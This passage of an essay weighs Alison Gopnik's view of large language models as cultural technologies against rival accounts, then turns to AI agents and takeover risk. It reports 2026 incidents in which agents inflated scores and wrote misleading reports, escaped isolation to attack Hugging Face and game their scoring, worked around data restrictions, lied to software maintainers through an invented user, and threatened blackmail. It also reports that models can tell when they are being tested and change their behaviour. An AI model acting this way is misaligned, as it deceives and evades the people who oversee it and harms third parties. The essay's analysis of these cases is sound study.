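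These results support Gopnik more than any of the mathematical results do. The models had to design experiments, learn from the results and come up with something new, and they did it badly. Their misleading write-ups also fit her complaint that models don't aim at truth. But the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, which fits less well with the stronger claim in her 2023 paper that language models don't distinguish true from false at all.

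But the test can't show that the models lacked innovation in particular. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still failed to match its score, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledgment. Imitation should have been enough, yet these models fell short, so some of the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea rather than having one. Owen and Bye also compared the models with a successful paper and give no figure for how ordinary researchers would do with the same 3,000 hours. They add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

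*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two case studies, similarly says that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that those tasks are only a narrow part of research.

### "Derrida in practice"

Gopnik told Cowen she liked a joke that language models are the revenge of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Postmodernists, she said, thought that with enough text you didn't have to worry about whether it made contact with an external reality. She described ChatGPT as "like Derrida in practice" because it turns text into more text without ever quite making that contact.

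Leif Weatherby, a literary theorist, would accept much of this description but deny that it describes a defect. In his book *Language Machines*, he draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who separated the meaning of a word from any direct link to a thing in the world. On this view, language works as a system, and a model trained only on text has not missed the source of language's value. Weatherby writes that language models capture language "as a cultural system, not as intelligence". Farrell quotes these passages in his Programmable Mutter post. In them, Weatherby criticises cognitive approaches in general, and Farrell draws the contrast with Gopnik's view.

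Weatherby and Gopnik are partly answering different questions, since he wants to explain how words can have meaning and she wants to know how anyone finds out what is true. A model can write meaningful sentences about a drug without having any evidence that the drug works. Weatherby's argument could therefore be right without undermining her test of designing experiments. It challenges her view more in mathematics, where a proof in Lean is correct because of how its lines relate to one another. Such a proof can establish something new without contact with an external reality.

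Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computers, names Gopnik and her coauthors in *A more interesting upside of AI*. He accepts the term "cultural technology" but rejects the idea that culture is "a less valuable substitute" for general intelligence. He likes the computer scientist Christopher Manning's observation that humans are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos. Humans were able to transform the planet because language let them coordinate their behaviour and pass it on.

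Gopnik would agree that culture is powerful, since she thinks print changed the world. But Underwood, unlike her, expects the technology itself to make new kinds of thought possible. His example is the image generator Midjourney, which lets users create a new visual style by choosing between pairs of pictures. The program turns their choices into a code they can use like a new adjective. Underwood thinks language models could similarly help people explore ways of thinking, and he sees no reason why this shouldn't lead to new ones.

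He compares this with writing, which began as a record of speech but later made the novel, the index and the scientific paper possible. The comparison supports his claim that a cultural technology can do more than pass on what people already know. It doesn't settle his disagreement with Gopnik about discovery, because scientists still had to do the experiments reported in those papers.

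## AI agents and the risk of takeover

The AI industry uses "agent" to mean a large model that runs in a loop with tools and memory. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. This loop can run for days. Developers also train many of these models by reward. Gopnik's critics object that such a system, unlike a library, chooses actions and changes things outside itself.

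Eagleman raised a version of this with her in May 2025. He expected the next wave of AI to be agents that run experiments and collect their own data. Gopnik agreed that this would be closer to what children do, and she had already accepted that AI might one day produce intelligent agents. But she called that "a much much harder lift", and her intuition was that large models were nearing their limits. The proofs of 2026 count against that intuition, but they don't show whether tools, memory and reward can turn a large model into an agent.

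### Card catalogues and thermostats

Shalizi answers the objection most bluntly, in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He describes a large model as a probability model of text, and a prompt as a request for a sample of what would probably come next. Prompting a model to "be an agent" therefore produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which he says is not an agent. He denies that models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. In his view, worrying that they will grow into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues "going feral".

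This is a good argument against taking a chatbot's talk about itself at face value. If a model writes that it longs to be free, we learn only that the sentence fits the conversation. But the text an AI agent writes includes commands. If it writes a command to delete someone's files, as a vandal might, and a computer runs it, the files are deleted even if the model was only imitating a vandal.

The thermostat comparison also works less well for AI agents. A thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again does something similar, unlike a model producing a single reply.

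Shalizi's essay includes a story from January 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program to prove theorems but had no computer to run it on. They gave cards with the program's rules to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person acted as one component. Together they proved the theorems, though Simon thought they were no more responsible for this than the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*. Shalizi uses the story to show how much an organisation can resemble a computer. It also shows that a system can do what none of its parts is trying to do, so a text predictor without goals could be part of an agent that has them.

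Shalizi grants in a footnote that developers can deliberately move a model away from the patterns of its training text, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback does this to some extent. He calls this "tilting" the distribution and is mostly interested in its uses for art.

The mathematics of a standard form of reinforcement learning for language models shows how much he concedes. Developers reward good results and penalise the model for drifting too far from what it learned from text. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model produces a series of actions *x*, *r*(*x*) the reward for it, and β the strength of the penalty. Ideally, training results in a model that produces *x* with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β).

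Anything the original model would never do keeps a probability of zero, so in that sense everything still comes from the text. But suppose the original model would take some action once in a million attempts, and that this action earns a reward of 14β while no other action earns anything. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the trained model takes it more than half the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction. Behavior that was extremely rare when the model imitated human writing can become normal because it is rewarded. This is fairly compatible with Gopnik's claim about where the models' abilities come from, but not with Shalizi's claim that they only produce text fitting an agent.

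Farrell and Shalizi partly addressed this in a May 2026 essay. They pointed out that although an optimizer adjusts a language model during training, the model itself isn't thereby an optimizer. They also cited research suggesting that models become less coherent as they reason for longer. The distinction between the optimizer and the model is correct, but it doesn't rule out the model having goals. Evolution selected foxes for leaving descendants, and a fox chasing a rabbit wants the rabbit even though it isn't thinking about descendants.

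### Playing a part

Farrell's August 2025 post in Programmable Mutter compares four ways of seeing large models as cultural technologies. Two are Gopnik's view and Weatherby's, which treats language as a system. A third, which Farrell calls interactionism, concerns how human minds respond to the models. It draws on Scott Atran's argument that people evolved to detect agents very quickly, so they see faces in clouds and imagine a god behind the lightning. This may explain why a chatbot seems like somebody, but it can't show that the impression is wrong. People have this tendency because some of the agents their ancestors detected were real predators.

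The fourth view comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who compare what models do to role play. In the game Twenty Questions, a human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model answers without having chosen an object, and its answers gradually narrow down what the object could be. The characters it plays are narrowed down in the same way. Its training text is full of stock characters, including the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself, and the right prompt will lead the model to play that character without any hidden self behind it.

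Up to this point, Shanahan's view supports Shalizi's. But Farrell reports that in later work Shanahan suggests people may eventually deal with entities resembling language models that seem to act purposefully in the world. The more such entities do, the harder it will be to tell role play from the real thing. Shanahan didn't yet think it very useful to say that models have beliefs or desires, except casually. Farrell deliberately doesn't say which of the four views is right.

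There is some evidence that models act out stories about AI. Anthropic's model Claude threatened blackmail in tests, and the company concluded that the original source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If its explanation is right, the behaviour came from human culture, as Gopnik would expect. But it would also mean that the golem story, besides being a mistake people make about machines, is part of what models learn from, and a model with tools could act on it.

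### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

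Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them. They did so even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The details are therefore less certain than the overall picture.

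The agents came closer to passing Gopnik's test of autonomous exploration than her library comparison suggests. They ran experiments together on the scoring system, though nobody had asked them to study it. But they did not learn the most important fact about it, that it didn't check how they had obtained their answers. They believed it would, and put enormous effort into getting around the check. They were also trying to raise their score, unlike Gopnik's son, who had nothing to gain by banging his avocado.

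Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

In a September assessment of more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude's actions were misaligned, but that the models "never deviated" from trying to solve the exercises people had given them. The models didn't hide what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

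### Borrowed goals

Gopnik reserves the word "agent" for systems with goals of their own, and it isn't obvious that any of these systems qualify. Claude was doing exercises that people had set, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. But wherever its goal came from, a system can cause harm if it keeps looking for ways to reach that goal and doesn't stop where a person would expect it to.

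Any long task can put people in an AI agent's way, even if the agent has no interest in power. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from a lecture by Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent needed the maintainers of a piece of software to accept malicious code, and so, Christiano said, it "ran into humans as an obstacle." The agent lied to them and invented another user to support its request.

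It still matters whether a goal is the system's own. An agent that breaks rules only to finish a task may stop once the task ends or someone withdraws it, whereas an agent with lasting aims of its own would have a reason to prevent people from stopping it.

Shalizi and Farrell responded to these events in the Economist in October 2026. In the version they republished the next month, *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), they acknowledge that agents have solved major mathematical problems and hacked into other people's websites. They say this has unsettled sceptics who see the models as "stochastic parrots". But they treat the excitement as a kind of religious faith, and note that one podcaster has compared the agents in the Hugging Face attack to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

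The storybook in their title keeps Shalizi's claim that the models are made of human culture. But unlike a card catalogue, which does nothing until someone consults it, a storybook that enacts itself takes actions. In 2025 Shalizi had dismissed the appearance of planning as a side effect of predicting text. The new image allows for real actions, so a model enacting a story about a break-in would actually break in.

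Evans has moved much further, since he now writes about AI systems as minds. Gopnik has mostly restated her view. Her July 2026 essay in *The Humanist Review* uses the golem again, though it came out before METR's investigation. The list of theoretical papers on her website includes nothing about large models newer than the *Science* article. Evans and Gopnik, two of that article's four authors, therefore no longer agree on what an AI agent is.

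### The golem and the forecasters

In the Los Angeles talk that the John Templeton Foundation reported, Gopnik described the superintelligent agent in takeover stories as "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley". She thinks that such stories don't describe what current systems are doing, and that the stories lead people to prepare for the wrong problems.

Farrell and Shalizi argued in May 2026 that the fear also comes from the science fiction of the 1990s, especially that of Vernor Vinge, who predicted that superhuman machines would soon end the human era. They point out that such myths are at least twenty years older than large language models. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) makes the same argument about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. In his view, Vinge's ideas and H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, monstrous servants that rebel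 against their masters, underlie the scenario even though it mentions neither.

People had this fear before there was any evidence for it, so how widespread or vivid it is should count for less. That doesn't make the fear false, since people also told stories about human flight for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Judging whether a takeover is likely requires looking at the reasons people now give for expecting it.

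In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave their views on AI takeover. Neither was answering Gopnik. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees a high risk of this within three years. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026).

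They argue that developers reward models for getting high scores, which is not the same as rewarding them for helping people, and that the models learn to exploit the difference. As models become more capable, people find it harder to check the models' work. This argument doesn't depend on AI being a golem. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems can tell when somebody is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

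Gopnik accepts part of this argument, since she told Cowen that training rewards models for what people like. But she takes human feedback as a sign that the intelligence comes from people, whereas Christiano worries that this feedback teaches models to please people without sharing their aims, and both could be right.

Hinton rejects her category claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports Hinton's view that AI systems are beings that will soon be much smarter than people. Hinton said in Toronto that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Gopnik mentioned one to Eagleman, though not in reply to Hinton. She said that babies only have to be as cute as possible, and adults will feed and look after them. But this works because evolution made adults want to care for babies, and Hinton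 fears that nobody knows how to make an AI system want what people want.

The case for a takeover is weakest when it moves from the incidents of 2026 to lasting control by AI. The agents cheated and broke into computers, but neither METR nor Anthropic found agents trying to rule anyone. Christiano's 10% estimate is an expert's judgment, not a measured frequency. Shalizi complains that people see a rising curve and assume it will go to infinity, which is a fair criticism of some forecasts. But a takeover wouldn't require infinite intelligence, only systems that people could no longer supervise or stop.

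Gopnik's coauthors also make the claim that large models aren't agents less reassuring. Farrell quotes an older essay in which Shalizi describes markets and bureaucracies as having an "implacable drive" to expand, though he avoids the word "purpose" because it is too human. On their account, these systems shape people's lives and can't care about the people they harm.

### What the fear displaces

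Gopnik told the Templeton Foundation's reporter that the golem story is "a distraction from the real worries", such as how to pay the people whose work trains the models and who is legally responsible for misinformation. She doesn't think a technology is safe just because it has no mind. She reminded Eagleman that people once ran electric wires through wooden houses, and that many houses burned down before there were building codes. That example supports strict rules for AI agents even if they are not intelligent.

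In their May essay, Farrell and Shalizi tell a more specific story about distraction. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person said it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

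The story suggests that a belief about future AI can damage institutions before the AI exists. But it is a single conversation, and the belief was that AI would be useful, not that it would seize power. Fear of a takeover can lead to very different advice. For example, according to Constantin, Christiano wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms "right now".

The takeover that Christiano describes would also depend on weak institutions. In the lecture that Gibbs reports, Christiano said an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame AI, the government or a technology company. Experienced officials and trustworthy news would make that confusion harder to create, so people who fear a takeover have a reason to protect the institutions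 that Farrell and Shalizi worry about.

Politicians have limited time, and a law against superintelligence would not help an author whose books a company used without payment. But some measures would serve both sides. If companies were legally responsible for what their agents do, OpenAI would be liable for the attack on Hugging Face whether or not its agents had minds.
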